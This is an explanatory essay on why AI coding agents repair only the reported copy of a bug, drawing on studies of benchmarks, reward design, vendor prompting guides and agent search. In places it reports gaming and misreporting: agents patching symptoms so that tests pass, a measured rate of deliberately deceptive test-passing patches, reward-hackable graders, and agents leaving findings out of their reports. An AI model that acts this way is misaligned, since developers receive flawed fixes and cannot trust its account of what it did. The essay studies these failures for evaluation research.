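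The crash happened while a program was replacing part of a string. The developers corrected the limit in the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check at the point of the crash that the value was a list. That stopped the reported crash, but replacing part of an array in the same way still made mruby read the wrong memory. The compiler also kept producing faulty instructions, so a program that didn't crash could silently use the wrong arguments.

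This patch scores 0 on the completeness measure because the only mistake is in the compiler, which the agent never touched. If the agent had searched for similar code and added the same check everywhere, it would have hidden more crashes and the patch would still have scored 0.

Agents often patch the place where a program crashes. Shen and colleagues examined an existing collection of 300 security bugs, in which a patch passed if it stopped one proof of concept (an input that triggers the vulnerability). Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the tasks. In 92 of the tasks, the developers had made their repair outside the functions named in the crash report. On those tasks, 64% of the agent's patches passed but changed a function that the report named. Some of these patches may be correct, since adding a check at the crash site can be a valid repair, but the figure suggests that the agent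 often repaired the visible symptom.

The researchers then built a harder set of 213 tasks, in which the correct fix is always outside the functions in the crash report. They tested each patch on other inputs that had crashed the original program, and checked that the program still handled harmless inputs correctly. The three best agents stopped the original input from crashing the program in more than 97% of tasks, but they stopped the related inputs as well in only 75% to 82%. In roughly one task in five, therefore, the patch blocked the reported input but let a similar one through. When the patch also had to preserve normal behaviour, the agents solved only about half of the tasks. The additional failures include patches that broke something as well as patches that left part of the flaw in place.

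These rates don't apply to bugs in general, because the researchers chose bugs whose cause is away from the crash. Such bugs still made up almost a third of the original 300 tasks. In the kernel, Bai and colleagues found that 10.3% of fixes were outside the directory where the crash occurred. These fixes took a median of 55 days, against 33 for the rest, which suggests that people find such bugs harder too.

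Shen and colleagues also found that about a quarter of agent patches for the original 300 tasks closely resembled the developers' patches, probably because the models had seen the developers' patches in training. An agent that reproduces a developer's patch from memory fixes the same places the developer did, so tests on well-known old bugs may make agents look more thorough than they would be on a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

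How researchers test a patch strongly affects whether they notice that it is incomplete. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) found that 24.8% of AI-written security patches were fully correct and hardly any of the rest came close, and it calls security repair an "all-or-nothing" ability. But its security score came from an attack that either worked or didn't, so a patch that blocked most ways of exploiting the flaw could not get partial credit. The all-or-nothing pattern may come at least partly from this scoring.

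Testing a fix against several attacks is better, but the benefit depends on where the attacks come from. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) wrote 429 security tests for 116 vulnerabilities, so most had more than one. They kept an attack only if the official fix blocked it. This rule removes attacks that exploit unrelated flaws, but it also removes any that expose a place the official fix missed, so a test set built this way could never have caught `forceDelete`.

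Agents sometimes fix more than the bug that the reported input triggers. *PatchIsland* (2026) describes a system of several AI agents that competed in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest in automated security. One of its tasks involved shadowsocks-libev, a program for routing internet traffic, which could read past the end of its input because of a faulty check on a keyword. The checks on two other keywords had similar flaws, and PatchIsland repaired all three in one patch because it had treated them as a single issue. However, the three flaws were close together in one function, and the organisers had planted them. The system did much worse on vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. Ten of its 14 plausible patches for these were wrong, compared with one of 33 for the planted ones. One inadequate patch caught the error when it occurred but left the faulty code unchanged.

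#### The 1Password experiment

The highest rate of incomplete fixes comes from the 1Password study of AI-written security patches. According to TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*, the researchers had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write 6,080 patches for six recently disclosed vulnerabilities. They sorted the results as follows:

| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
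| Fully resolved the vulnerability | 26% |
| Left at least one existing way to exploit it | 49.3% |
| Fixed it but changed how the application behaved | 20.1% |
| Introduced a new security problem | 2.3% |
| Failed to fix it and added another way to exploit it | 2.2% |

The researchers named such patches FLAWED, for "Fix-Like Artifacts With Embedded Defects". Apart from the small last group, the 49.3% is an upper limit for partial fixes in this experiment, because it also includes patches that closed none of the ways in. More than a third of the patches that fixed the vulnerability, with or without a change in behaviour, were fragile and did not fully deal with the underlying problem.

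The 6,080 patches amount to about a thousand attempts at each of six vulnerabilities. That is enough to show how the two models do on those six, but six is too few to show how they would do on security bugs in general, since one or two unusually hard cases could move the average a long way. 1Password also sells security products and has released a tool for evaluating AI-written patches, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that such patches need checking. The figures are still useful, but they would be more so if an independent group repeated the test on more vulnerabilities.

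The models fully resolved the vulnerability in 65% of attempts when the researchers gave them correct guidance about it, and in 15.2% when the guidance was incorrect. The overall figure of 26% may therefore depend on how many attempts came with good, bad or no guidance. The gap also means that a user's description of a bug can greatly affect how much of it gets fixed.

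## How agents read the scope of a request

An agent that fixes a bug in only one place may have done what the user asked. Zhu's account fits this explanation, since he reported one bug each time and the AI changed only the place he had reported. But users rarely say how much of the code a request to fix a bug covers.

### What "fix this null check" can mean

A null check tests that a value exists before the code uses it. Suppose an online shop's Java code contains this one:

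```
if (order != null || order.isPaid()) {
    ship(order);
}
```

The programmer wrote `||` ("or") but should have written `&&` ("and"). If there is no order, Java checks the second half of the condition, which looks up the payment status of the missing order, and the program crashes. If there is an order, the first half is already true, so the shop ships it whether or not the customer has paid. A developer who has seen the crash opens the file and tells an agent to "fix this null check".

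On the narrowest reading, the agent should change only `||` to `&&` on that line. On a wider reading, it should fix the whole function, including a second faulty check a few lines down. On the widest reading, "this null check" means a kind of mistake, and the agent should correct it wherever it occurs in the shop's code. The word "this" favours the single line, but people also use it to point to an example of a general problem.

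A colleague would think about why the developer asked. The developer wants the shop to stop crashing, and the same mistake in the code for gift orders will crash it too. A colleague who noticed the second mistake would assume the developer wanted to hear about it. If there were a reason to keep the change small, such as a release due in an hour or another team looking after gift orders, the colleague would fix one line and mention the other.

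How an agent should read a request also depends on what the developer already knows. If she knows of five faulty checks and names only one, she probably has a reason for leaving out the other four. But if she knows of only one because she has seen a single crash, the agent can't infer from her report whether she wants the others fixed. Most developers who report a bug that is repeated elsewhere probably haven't found the other copies.

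An agent usually knows less about the situation than a colleague would. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* compares Claude to a brilliant new employee who doesn't yet know how the team works. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends giving the reason for a request, because the model tends to do better when it knows the intent. For example, "Fix this null check, we're shipping unpaid orders" would give the agent the purpose that a colleague might have guessed. Anthropic gives no figures for how much this helps.

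### What Anthropic and OpenAI document about their models

The strongest support for the scope explanation comes from Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*. Anthropic writes that the model takes prompts literally, "does not silently generalize an instruction from one item to another", and doesn't infer requests the user didn't make. In Anthropic's example, a user who wants a format applied to every section has to say so. An agent that treated bugs the same way would fix the reported null check and leave the one for gift orders. Anthropic presents this literalness mainly as an advantage, because it makes the model precise and predictable.

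The effect is stronger at lower effort settings. Effort controls how much computation the model spends on a task, and Opus 4.8 has five levels, from low to max. Anthropic says the model keeps its work to what the user asked at low and medium, and uses its tools much more in coding and search at high and xhigh. The company recommends xhigh, the second-highest level, for most coding. At a low setting, the model could therefore fix only the instance it was shown, both because it reads the request more narrowly and because it runs fewer searches that might find the same bug elsewhere. Anthropic doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 looks for other instances at higher settings.

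Other Claude models behave differently, and successive releases haven't all changed in the same direction. Anthropic's *Claude 4 best practices* says the company trained the models from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 to follow instructions more precisely than their predecessors, so customers who liked the older models going "above and beyond" might now have to ask for it. Anthropic says Opus 4.5 and 4.6 have the opposite problem and tend to add extra files, unnecessary abstractions and unrequested flexibility. Opus 4.8 again interprets requests literally. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that Opus 5 can expand a task by adding steps or applying its own judgement about what the task should be. Fable 5 occasionally takes unrequested actions, such as drafting an email, and at higher effort it may tidy code that it was only supposed to fix.

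Anthropic lists "initiative and scope" among the differences between Sonnet 5.5 and Sonnet 5 but doesn't say how they changed. Its list of differences between Opus 5.5 and Opus 5 doesn't mention scope, which suggests that those two models behave much alike in this respect.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* describes the model as interpreting prompts "in a literal and thorough manner". If the same bug appears in several places, an agent that reads the request literally would fix only the instance it was shown. Being thorough might lead it to look for the others, unless "thorough" only means that the model carries out every instruction it receives. GPT-5.5 runs at medium effort by default, and OpenAI advises raising it only when tests show a measurable gain, because more effort can also lead to unnecessary searching.

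The study of missing access checks included both of these literal models. Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, left gaps in coverage more often than Codex, running GPT-5.5. The counts were small, and literalness alone doesn't explain the difference, since both companies call their models literal.

A model that does more than the user asked won't necessarily fix more copies of a bug. The extra work that Anthropic describes is mostly new files, abstractions and tidying. An agent can do all of that around the reported null check and never search for a second one. The companies wrote these guides to help customers adjust their prompts, so the guides describe tendencies without measuring them. Their examples don't involve copies of a bug.

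### What the harness adds

The harness's standing instructions can also change how the agent reads a request. Bolin explains that Codex comes with different instructions for different models. In *gpt_5_1_prompt.md*, the set for GPT-5.1, OpenAI tells the agent to fix the root cause instead of applying "surface-level patches", to keep changes minimal, and to work with "surgical precision" in an existing codebase. OpenAI also tells it, "Do not attempt to fix unrelated bugs or broken tests," but allows it to mention such bugs in its closing message.

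OpenAI doesn't define "unrelated", so an agent could read the word as including or excluding a sibling bug. The faulty check for gift orders contains the same mistake as the reported one, which makes the two related. But it is in a different function, and neither bug causes the other, so an agent could reasonably leave it alone.

The line about root causes doesn't resolve this question. It is an instruction to trace a symptom back to its source, which the agent in the mruby example failed to do. The shop's two faulty checks don't share a source in the code, because each line is wrong by itself. An agent can fully fix the root cause of the reported crash and leave the other check unchanged.

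The same file also contains instructions that seem to favour completeness. OpenAI tells the agent not to stop at partial fixes and to finish only when it is sure that it has solved the problem. But an agent that takes the problem to be one line can follow these instructions by fixing that line and stopping.

OpenAI has also published a starter prompt that points towards a wider reading. It appears in the *Codex Prompting Guide*, for developers who build their own agents on OpenAI's Codex models. In it, OpenAI tells the agent to deal with the core of the request, "not just a symptom or a narrow slice", and to cover "all relevant surfaces" so that the application behaves consistently. The prompt omits the line about leaving unrelated bugs alone. An agent with this prompt has more reason to correct both of the shop's checks than one with the GPT-5.1 instructions. Codex users may therefore see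 different behaviour depending on the model and the instructions that come with it.

Anthropic reports in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) that it cut over 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, and now relies more on the model's judgement. For example, it replaced a rule to write no comments by default with one to match the surrounding code. Anthropic found no measurable loss on its coding evaluations, but it doesn't say whether those included bugs that also occurred elsewhere in the codebase.

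Users can also narrow the scope without meaning to. Anthropic suggests restraining Opus 4.5 and 4.6 by telling them to make only changes that are "directly requested or clearly necessary". A team might put that line in its standing instructions and later switch to Opus 4.8, which already takes requests literally. The old line would make a narrow reading even more likely. Anthropic advises developers to re-test advice written for one model before applying it to another.

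### Why a narrow patch is often better

A reviewer can check a one-line patch in a minute. If the agent changes the same condition in 14 files, the reviewer has to understand all 14, including some she may never have opened. Small patches are also easier to undo, because developers can revert one fix without losing the others.

Someone may also be working on code that the user didn't mention. In its starter prompt, OpenAI warns the agent that the project may contain the user's unfinished changes and tells it never to revert them unless the user asks. An agent that fixes the same bug across the project is more likely to encounter such changes than one that edits a single line.

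The most serious risk is that the agent will break code that was correct. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon measured this with two small models in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026). They chose 20 programming-contest problems and 40 C++ programs that people had submitted for each, some correct and some faulty. They gave a model one program at a time, told it that the program might or might not contain bugs, and had it make any repairs. They then gave the result back to the model as if it were new, for many rounds. In some runs the model rewrote the whole file each time, and in others it chose the most important bug and replaced only the lines involved.

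The damage rate is the share of rounds in which a correct program became faulty, and the repair rate is the share in which a faulty program became correct:

| Model and type of edit | Damage rate, starting from correct programs | Repair rate, starting from faulty programs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one bug at a time | 29.3% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole file | 16.5% | 10.1% |
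| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one bug at a time | 42.4% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whole file | 9.9% | 1.9% |

These figures come from runs in which the model always chose its most likely next word. All the rates were lower in runs that allowed some randomness. Gemini did better in one setting, when it rewrote whole files starting from faulty programs, where its repair rate of 10.1% was higher than its damage rate of 7.3%.

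Some runs never settled on a final version. In one, Gemini removed a `+ 1` from a formula, then put it back in the next round. The researchers found a pattern in Qwen's internal activity that indicated whether the model judged a program to be faulty. When they suppressed that pattern, Qwen stopped editing, so it neither broke correct programs nor repaired faulty ones.

This is good evidence against letting a model edit code because it vaguely suspects a bug, but weaker evidence against repairing siblings. Wang-Lin and colleagues gave the models no example of a bug and no test results, so each model had to guess what might be wrong. An agent that has just repaired the shop's null check has an example of the mistake to look for, and it can usually run tests afterwards. Larger models would probably also do less damage than these two. Both models broke more programs when they changed a few lines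 at a time than when they rewrote the whole file. The researchers think rewriting the whole file helped the models keep the program's logic consistent.

False siblings are still a real danger. This correct line, for example, gives free delivery to a shopper who has no account or is new:

```
if (customer == null || customer.isNew())
```

An agent that changed every `||` after a null check would break it.

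### Does narrow scope excuse the agent from looking?

Someone defending a single-instance fix could argue like this:

1. The user asked for a repair in one place.
2. An agent should change only what the user asked it to change.
3. The siblings are in other places, so the agent should not edit them.
4. The agent therefore has no reason to look for them or mention them.

Users often do ask for a repair in one place, but many bug reports describe a symptom and leave the agent to find where the bug is. A report that totals are sometimes a cent too low, for example, doesn't limit the agent to one input field. Agents also leave repairs unfinished when the request is clearly broad. The agents in the PolyHunk experiment left the repair to JacksonDatabind_103 unfinished even though they had to make every test pass, so a narrow reading of the request can't explain that failure.

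The rule of changing only what the user asked for is reasonable, but it is too strict when copies of a bug are close together. If a second faulty null check is three lines below the first, the reviewer is already reading that function and can check both fixes at once. In Firefox, for example, most groups of similar fixes were inside a single method. The rule makes more sense for copies in distant files or another team's code, which the agent should normally leave unedited.

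But that doesn't justify skipping the search, because searching changes no code and so can't break anything, make the patch harder to review or interfere with anyone's work. How much time and money it takes depends on the bug. A text search for `!= null ||` takes seconds. If the mistake is a missing check, as in five of the television drivers, the agent may have to read dozens of functions, and a user who wanted a quick repair might not want to pay for that. The agent can then reasonably skip the search and say that it hasn't looked.

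An agent can usually mention a sibling bug in one sentence. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 instructions let the agent mention even unrelated bugs. For narrow tasks with Opus 5, Anthropic suggests telling the model that if it sees a better approach, it should say so briefly and continue with the task "rather than quietly narrowing, widening, or transforming it". Both companies therefore distinguish telling the user about something from acting on it.

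An agent that mentions sibling bugs may report too many false ones. The models in the over-fixing study regularly claimed to see bugs in correct programs, and a user who gets a dozen false alarms with every repair will stop reading them. Some completion reports must also be short. After a small change to one file, OpenAI limits GPT-5.1 to two to five sentences or at most three bullet points, which is enough to name two other places with the same mistake but not everything that looked suspicious. Both problems are reasons to list only places the agent has checked.

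An agent may also find a sibling bug and not report it. Anthropic explains that if a user tells Opus 4.8 to "be conservative" or report only severe problems in a code review, the model may examine the code just as thoroughly and find the bugs, but leave out those it considers too minor. Anthropic observed this only in reviews, but a standing instruction of that kind could also lead an agent to omit siblings from its report on a completed repair. If the report doesn't mention siblings, the user can't tell whether the agent looked for them without checking the record of its searches.

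### Fix one, list the rest, or fix them all

Zhu's three money lines show how the possible responses differ. Suppose the project contained all three at the same time and no other money lines, as well as the shipping form with the parcel's weight.

| What the agent does | Completeness | Wrong edits | What the user learns about the other two lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the reported line and says no more | 1/3 | 0 | Nothing |
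| Fixes the reported line and lists the other two | 1/3 | 0 | Where they are |
| Replaces every `double.tryParse` | 2/3 | 1 | That one has changed |
| Checks every candidate and fixes all three money lines | 1 | 0 | That both have changed |

The silent fix and the fix with a list produce the same patch, so a benchmark based only on patches gives them the same score. But with the list, Zhu could have had the other two lines repaired that day instead of running into them later.

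Listing the other instances without fixing them is a good default when the user is there to read the list. It keeps the patch small and leaves the decision to someone who may know that one of the places is correct or belongs to another team. It works less well when an agent runs overnight or as part of an automated process, because the patch may be in use before anyone reads the list. The user also has to reply before the agent fixes the others, which can be tedious if the copies are obvious.

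Fixing every copy of a bug is better when the copies are few, the repair is the same each time, and tests cover the affected code. It also makes sense when delay is dangerous. In Apache InLong, the AI-written patches that covered `forceDelete` went beyond the report and would have closed a hole that stayed open for three years after the official fix. If the agent puts each repair in a separate patch, reviewers can still accept some and reject others.

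Fixing only the reported bug without mentioning others serves the user well if she already knows about the other copies or if there aren't any. Usually there aren't any, and then all of these careful responses lead to the same patch. The agent that looked for copies has only spent a little longer on the task.

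## What tests and training reward

An agent that fixes one copy of a bug can get full marks on a benchmark, because the benchmark checks only the behaviour its tests cover. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for bug fixing, takes its tasks from 12 Python projects on GitHub. Each task consists of an issue, the code from before the developers fixed it, and the tests that came with their fix. The agent sees the issue and the code but not the tests.

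Two groups of tests determine whether a patch passes, as Wu, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *BenchChecker*. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the buggy code and must pass after the patch, to show that it repaired what they check. Pass-to-pass tests already passed and must still pass, to show that the patch broke nothing they cover. If any test in either group fails, the whole patch fails.

Before adding a task to a collection of coding tasks, curators check that the developers' fix passes the tests and the original code doesn't. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this check doesn't show that only correct fixes pass. A developer who repairs five copies of a bug may write a test for only one of them, and a developer who overlooks a copy has no reason to test it.

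### The same check as a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the attempts that earned more reward more likely in future. For coding agents the reward often comes from the benchmark's own check. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, call this the standard recipe and write it as a product over the m hidden tests:

```
reward = o1 × o2 × ... × om
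```

Each `o` is 1 if that test passes and 0 if it fails, so a single failure makes the reward 0. *FC-SWE* (2026) uses SWE-bench's official check in both training and evaluation, but on different tasks.

Suppose a project has the same bug in five places and the hidden tests cover only the reported one. An agent that repairs that place correctly earns 1. An agent that repairs all five also earns 1, provided it breaks nothing. If each of the four extra edits has an independent 1% chance of breaking an existing test, the chance that the full repair passes is:

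```
0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.99^4 ≈ 0.96
```

The narrow patch therefore earns 1 on average and the full repair about 0.96.

Turn limits in training can also discourage an agent from searching for the other copies. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) stop each training attempt after 100 turns and give no reward to one that runs out. An agent that spends 20 turns looking for them has fewer left for the repair that the tests check. They also tried deducting reward for long attempts, but the model's accuracy later collapsed, so their final method has no such penalty.

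The full repair's disadvantage of about 4% could easily reverse. If hidden tests cover at least one of the other four places in a share q of such tasks, the narrow patch earns 1 − q on average, and the full repair does better once q exceeds about 4%. The result therefore depends heavily on q, which none of these training studies measured.

The way training uses the reward weakens this effect further. GRPO, the method Zhang and colleagues used, compares several attempts at the same task, and the model learns only if their rewards differ. If eight attempts all repair just the tested copy and pass, the model learns nothing. If four are narrow and four are full repairs, all eight still pass about 85% of the time (0.99 to the 16th power). Training makes full repairs less likely only in the other 15% of cases. The main problem with this reward is therefore that it doesn't encourage the model to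 search for siblings, though it also slightly discourages the search.

Partial credit for passing tests still gives an agent no reward for fixing an identical bug that no test covers. Some training methods base the reward on the fraction of tests that pass, but most of those tests protect existing behaviour. Xu and colleagues warn that the penalty for breaking something can then outweigh the reward for progress and discourage agents from making changes. Their own method gives more weight to tests that few attempts pass. A model trained with it scored 38.3% on SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of 500 tasks, compared with 34.6% with the all-or-nothing reward.

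### What the graders miss

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, October 2026) shows how much a grade depends on the choice of tests. The researchers collected 112 security bugs from 84 open-source projects. They checked whether each patch stopped the crash, then ran the project's existing tests, and finally ran the maintainer tests, which the project's developers had written alongside their fix.

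| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed existing tests | Passed maintainer tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Opus 4.7, the newest model in the study, stopped 101 of the 112 crashes, but 33 of those patches failed the maintainer tests. The existing tests, which correspond to SWE-bench's pass-to-pass group, caught few of the faulty patches.

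One of the bugs was in PHP's `range` function, which produces a list of values between two limits. The call `range(9.9, [])` crashed because PHP treated the mixed inputs as text. The maintainers corrected the check that recognises text. A more defensive patch could instead raise an error just before the crash if either input isn't text, but that would also reject `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is supposed to accept. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's older tests, but the defensive one fails the maintainer test.

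The defensive patch, though, breaks a valid call rather than missing a copy of the bug. A patch can fail maintainer tests for many reasons, and Le and colleagues don't say how many of the 33 left part of the flaw in place. Some may be correct, because a test can check for details that nobody gave the agent. Zhang and colleagues found at least one such test in 55% of the 2,001 tasks they judged in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks. Le and colleagues also ran each condition only once, so small differences may be chance, but the gap of almost 30 points for Opus 4.7 is too large to dismiss as chance.

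In the same study, when Sonnet 4.0 could read the proof-of-concept programs for 62 Go bugs, the number of crashes it stopped rose from 43 to 59, but the number of its patches that passed the maintainers' tests rose only from 26 to 30. Seeing the crash check mainly helped the agent pass that check. An agent that can run a test for one faulty place may likewise concentrate on that place, whatever its training rewarded.

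In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write extra tests for SWE-bench, then reviewed by hand the cases where an agent's patch and the developers' patch gave different results. They found 36 tasks with inadequate tests and 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had marked as passing. Errors in the software that read the test results had also let wrong patches through.

In one task, a function in the charting library seaborn had to fit a curve to points with missing values. The original test removed the x and y values from the same rows. An agent's patch dropped missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if the two lists had different lengths. The patch passed the original test but failed an additional one in which only x had a missing value.

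Later projects have found the same weakness on a larger scale. According to Zhang and colleagues, the strengthened tests in SWE-ABS, a 2026 successor to UTBoost, reject a fifth of the patches that pass SWE-bench Verified. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) describes the TestJack project, which refuted 34.4% of 4,487 passing attempts on five benchmarks. The maintainers of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks for version 2. Rajan then used an AI model to attack 100 tasks from that version, and the tests for 23 still accepted a patch that didn't properly solve the problem.

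Such rates depend on how hard someone searches for patches that pass the tests but behave differently from the developers' fix. Across 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a deceptive patch of this kind for 22%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 58%.

#### Weak tests in the training data

The same weakness affects the tasks that researchers use for training. Rajan examined 873 attempts from the training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent. Its makers had kept each attempt because the patch passed the tests. An AI reviewer judged 6.9% of the patches wrong, including one that loaded only 400 of a project's 589 language-specific text readers. No person checked these judgements, and a second AI reviewer put the share somewhat higher.

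Zhang and colleagues report a much higher rate of wrong patches, 26%, among 1,854 distinct passing patches that a small model wrote during their audit. They counted a patch as wrong only if some input gave the same result in the original program and the developers' repaired version but a different result after the agent's patch. This method can detect behavior that the patch broke, but it can't detect an unfixed copy of the bug, because code the agent never touched still behaves as it did in the original. The 26% therefore excludes patches whose only fault is a missed copy.

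Liu, Wang and colleagues searched for incomplete fixes more deliberately, by having an AI model write plausible but wrong patches for 17,861 training tasks. Some of these patches were partial fixes that handled the reported case but not the general one. On 5,351 tasks, or 30%, at least one wrong patch earned the full reward. The researchers don't say how many of the rewarded patches were partial fixes, and a partial fix doesn't necessarily miss the same bug elsewhere in the codebase.

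### Whether training taught agents to stop

This evidence shows that graders accept incomplete fixes and that some training uses such graders, but it doesn't show that training taught agents not to look for other instances of the same bug. Le and colleagues argue that every false pass trains a model to write similar surface-level patches, but they didn't train a model to test this.

Experiments with stricter tests have given mixed results. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained two copies of a small model on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the original tests and the other with strengthened ones. After 200 steps, the copy trained with the stricter tests solved 59.1% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. The other never exceeded 55.5% in its first 350 steps. This suggests that false passes harm training, but the researchers ran each version only once.

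Zhang and colleagues ran a similar comparison three times and saw no detectable change in benchmark scores. They had added tests to 143 of 512 tasks, and these caught about a quarter of the wrong patches. In the two runs where they could measure it, the model trained on the stricter tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points more often than a model that had never trained on them. Perhaps too few tasks had new tests to change the model's behaviour. The added tests also checked whether a patch broke something new, so they did not reward a more complete repair.

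Neither experiment measured whether the model repaired siblings, because both relied on benchmark scores.

Efforts to make rewards fairer could remove tests that encourage a wider search. In one SWE-Gym task from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, the hidden tests require a second operation that isn't in the issue. In 40 training attempts, the model did what the issue described 30 times without earning a reward, and the only attempt that earned one went beyond the issue. Zhang and colleagues class this as a faulty test because the agent had no way to find out about the second operation.

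If the request defines the task, an audit can reasonably fail a hidden test that checks for something the issue doesn't mention. But the same audit could also fail a test for an unreported copy of the bug. Zhang and colleagues repair some faulty tasks by adding the missing requirement to the issue, and Liu, Wang and colleagues do something similar. An agent that learns from the rewritten task practices following a fuller description, but not finding the other copies itself. Which tests count as fair therefore depends partly on how an agent ought to read a request.

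Outsiders can't check how much of this applies to Claude or Codex, including whether their hidden tests covered other instances of the same bug. Wu and colleagues note that model makers typically don't disclose their training data. Open projects disclose more. Liu, Wang and colleagues name the three collections they drew on, and the makers of SWE-agent-LM-32B released the attempts it was trained on.

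### Habits from human commits

Agents may also have learned narrow repairs from people. A model trained on many commits, which are saved changes to a project, learns from many small bug fixes. Most are small because the bug occurred in only one place, but in others the developer missed identical bugs elsewhere or left them for later. A model could learn to imitate both kinds of fix without being rewarded for it.

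Wu and colleagues provide some support for this view. More than 85% of the projects behind six bug-fixing benchmarks appear in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models, and more than half of the benchmarks' fixes survive in later versions of those projects. But these are snapshots of code after the repair, so they don't show whether a developer fixed five places in one commit or in five. A model would need to see the changes themselves to learn how narrow they were, and the study doesn't test whether that happens.

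The two explanations overlap because many training tasks take their tests from human fixes. When a developer misses a copy of the bug, the model gets a narrow patch to imitate and tests that don't cover the missed copy. Testing a model before and after reinforcement learning would help separate the explanations. If the model already leaves copies unfixed before this training, the later rewards can't have created the habit, though they may have preserved it.

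### An experiment that would test the training explanation

Researchers could plant the same mistake in several places in each of many codebases and write requests that each report only one place. They would train one version of an open model with a hidden test for the reported place and another with hidden tests for every place, keeping everything else equal and repeating each training run several times. They would then test both versions and the original model on new codebases where every copy of a bug is known, measuring the share of copies each model fixes and counting its wrong edits.

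In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), an agent inserts a bug, confirms that a minimum number of tests fail, and then removes or weakens some of the tests that would catch it. Researchers could adapt this procedure to plant five copies of the same bug and hide the tests for all five from the repairing agent.

If every attempt at a training task misses a sibling bug, every attempt earns 0 and the model learns nothing from GRPO. The first tasks should therefore have siblings that the model sometimes repairs, such as exact copies in the same file. The codebases should also contain false siblings, which resemble the bug but are correct, with tests that cover them. Otherwise, the model may learn to replace every similar line. Some requests should clearly limit the repair to one place, so that the model also learns when to leave siblings alone.

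If training on the single test lowered completeness below the original model's, that would be strong evidence that such rewards train agents to stop early. If completeness stayed the same with the single test but rose with tests for every place the bug occurs, narrow rewards would have failed to correct the model's existing habit of stopping early. If neither kind of training made much difference, the cause would more likely be how agents search.

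## Whether agents can find the copies, and when they look

An agent may miss a copy of a bug because it searches and fails to find it, or because it doesn't search by default when given an ordinary bug report. The difference matters because better search tools don't help an agent that never uses them. Both failures look the same in a benchmark that checks only the final patch.

### What the search involves

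Suppose an agent has repaired the shop's faulty condition, `order != null || order.isPaid()`. To find other copies of the bug, it first has to turn the mistake into a rule that doesn't mention orders. The rule could be that the second half of an `||` condition must not use a value that the first half has shown to be null.

The agent then needs a query. These three conditions all break the rule:

```
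if (giftOrder != null || giftOrder.isPaid())
if (null != refund || refund.isPaid())
if (Objects.nonNull(invoice) || invoice.isPaid())
```

A search for `!= null ||` finds only the first of the three, while `||` finds them all, along with every correct condition that contains an "or". A sensible agent starts with the narrow query and widens it after seeing how else the project tests for missing values.

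Each match also needs checking. The narrow query would return this line too:

```
if (coupon != null || customer.isMember())
```

It is correct because the second half doesn't use the coupon. The agent can check this by comparing two names. To check `msg_len > 15` in a television driver, it has to look up the size of the message buffer, which may mean opening another file.

The agent must also keep track of what it has covered. If a query returns 60 matches and the agent opens 20, it has not checked the other 40, although it could truthfully say that it searched the project. Long sessions make coverage harder to track, because the harness may replace the list of matches with a summary.

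Losses at each step multiply. If the query matches 80% of the siblings, the agent recognises 90% of those as faulty, and it repairs 90% of the ones it recognises, then it fixes about 65% of them:

```
0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.65
```

These numbers are invented to illustrate how an agent that does every step fairly well can still leave a third of the sibling bugs unfixed.

### What agents do with an ordinary bug report

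In April 2026 an engineer tested Claude Opus 4.6 on nine bugs in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and described the results on the website of CNCF, the foundation that hosts the project. Developers were still working on fixes for all nine, and the agent received only the issue description. In the first setup, the agent could query a retrieval tool, an index that returns pieces of code by keyword or meaning. In the second, it had a full copy of the code and ordinary search commands. In the third, it had both.

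In early runs, agents that had both the retrieval tool and the local copy skipped the tool entirely when the issue named specific files. This fits the idea that agents search less when a report points to one place, but the engineer mentions it only in passing and gives no count. The agents may also have searched the local copy with ordinary commands, and opening a file named in the issue is a sensible first step. In the main runs, the engineer required every agent with the retrieval tool to use it before proposing a fix, so only the runs without the tool show how agents search by default.

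The main runs give more evidence about when agents stop. One bug affected how Kubernetes sorts the statuses of containers, the packaged programs it runs. The agent with only the retrieval tool fixed one sorting function and missed a second, the experiment's closest example of a missed sibling. Another repair needed two changes, and the codebase already contained part of the fix. Both agents with a local copy saw that part and stopped without making the second change.

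A shortage of time doesn't explain most of the misses. Each session could last five minutes, and the one that missed the second sorting function ended after 94 seconds. Only one of the 27 sessions reached the limit, although it was one of the two that missed the second change in the other bug. The engineer concludes that agents "stop once the immediate issue appears resolved". That fits these runs, but they cover only nine bugs and one model. Most of the missed changes were also adjustments that the main repair required elsewhere in the system, not copies of the same mistake.

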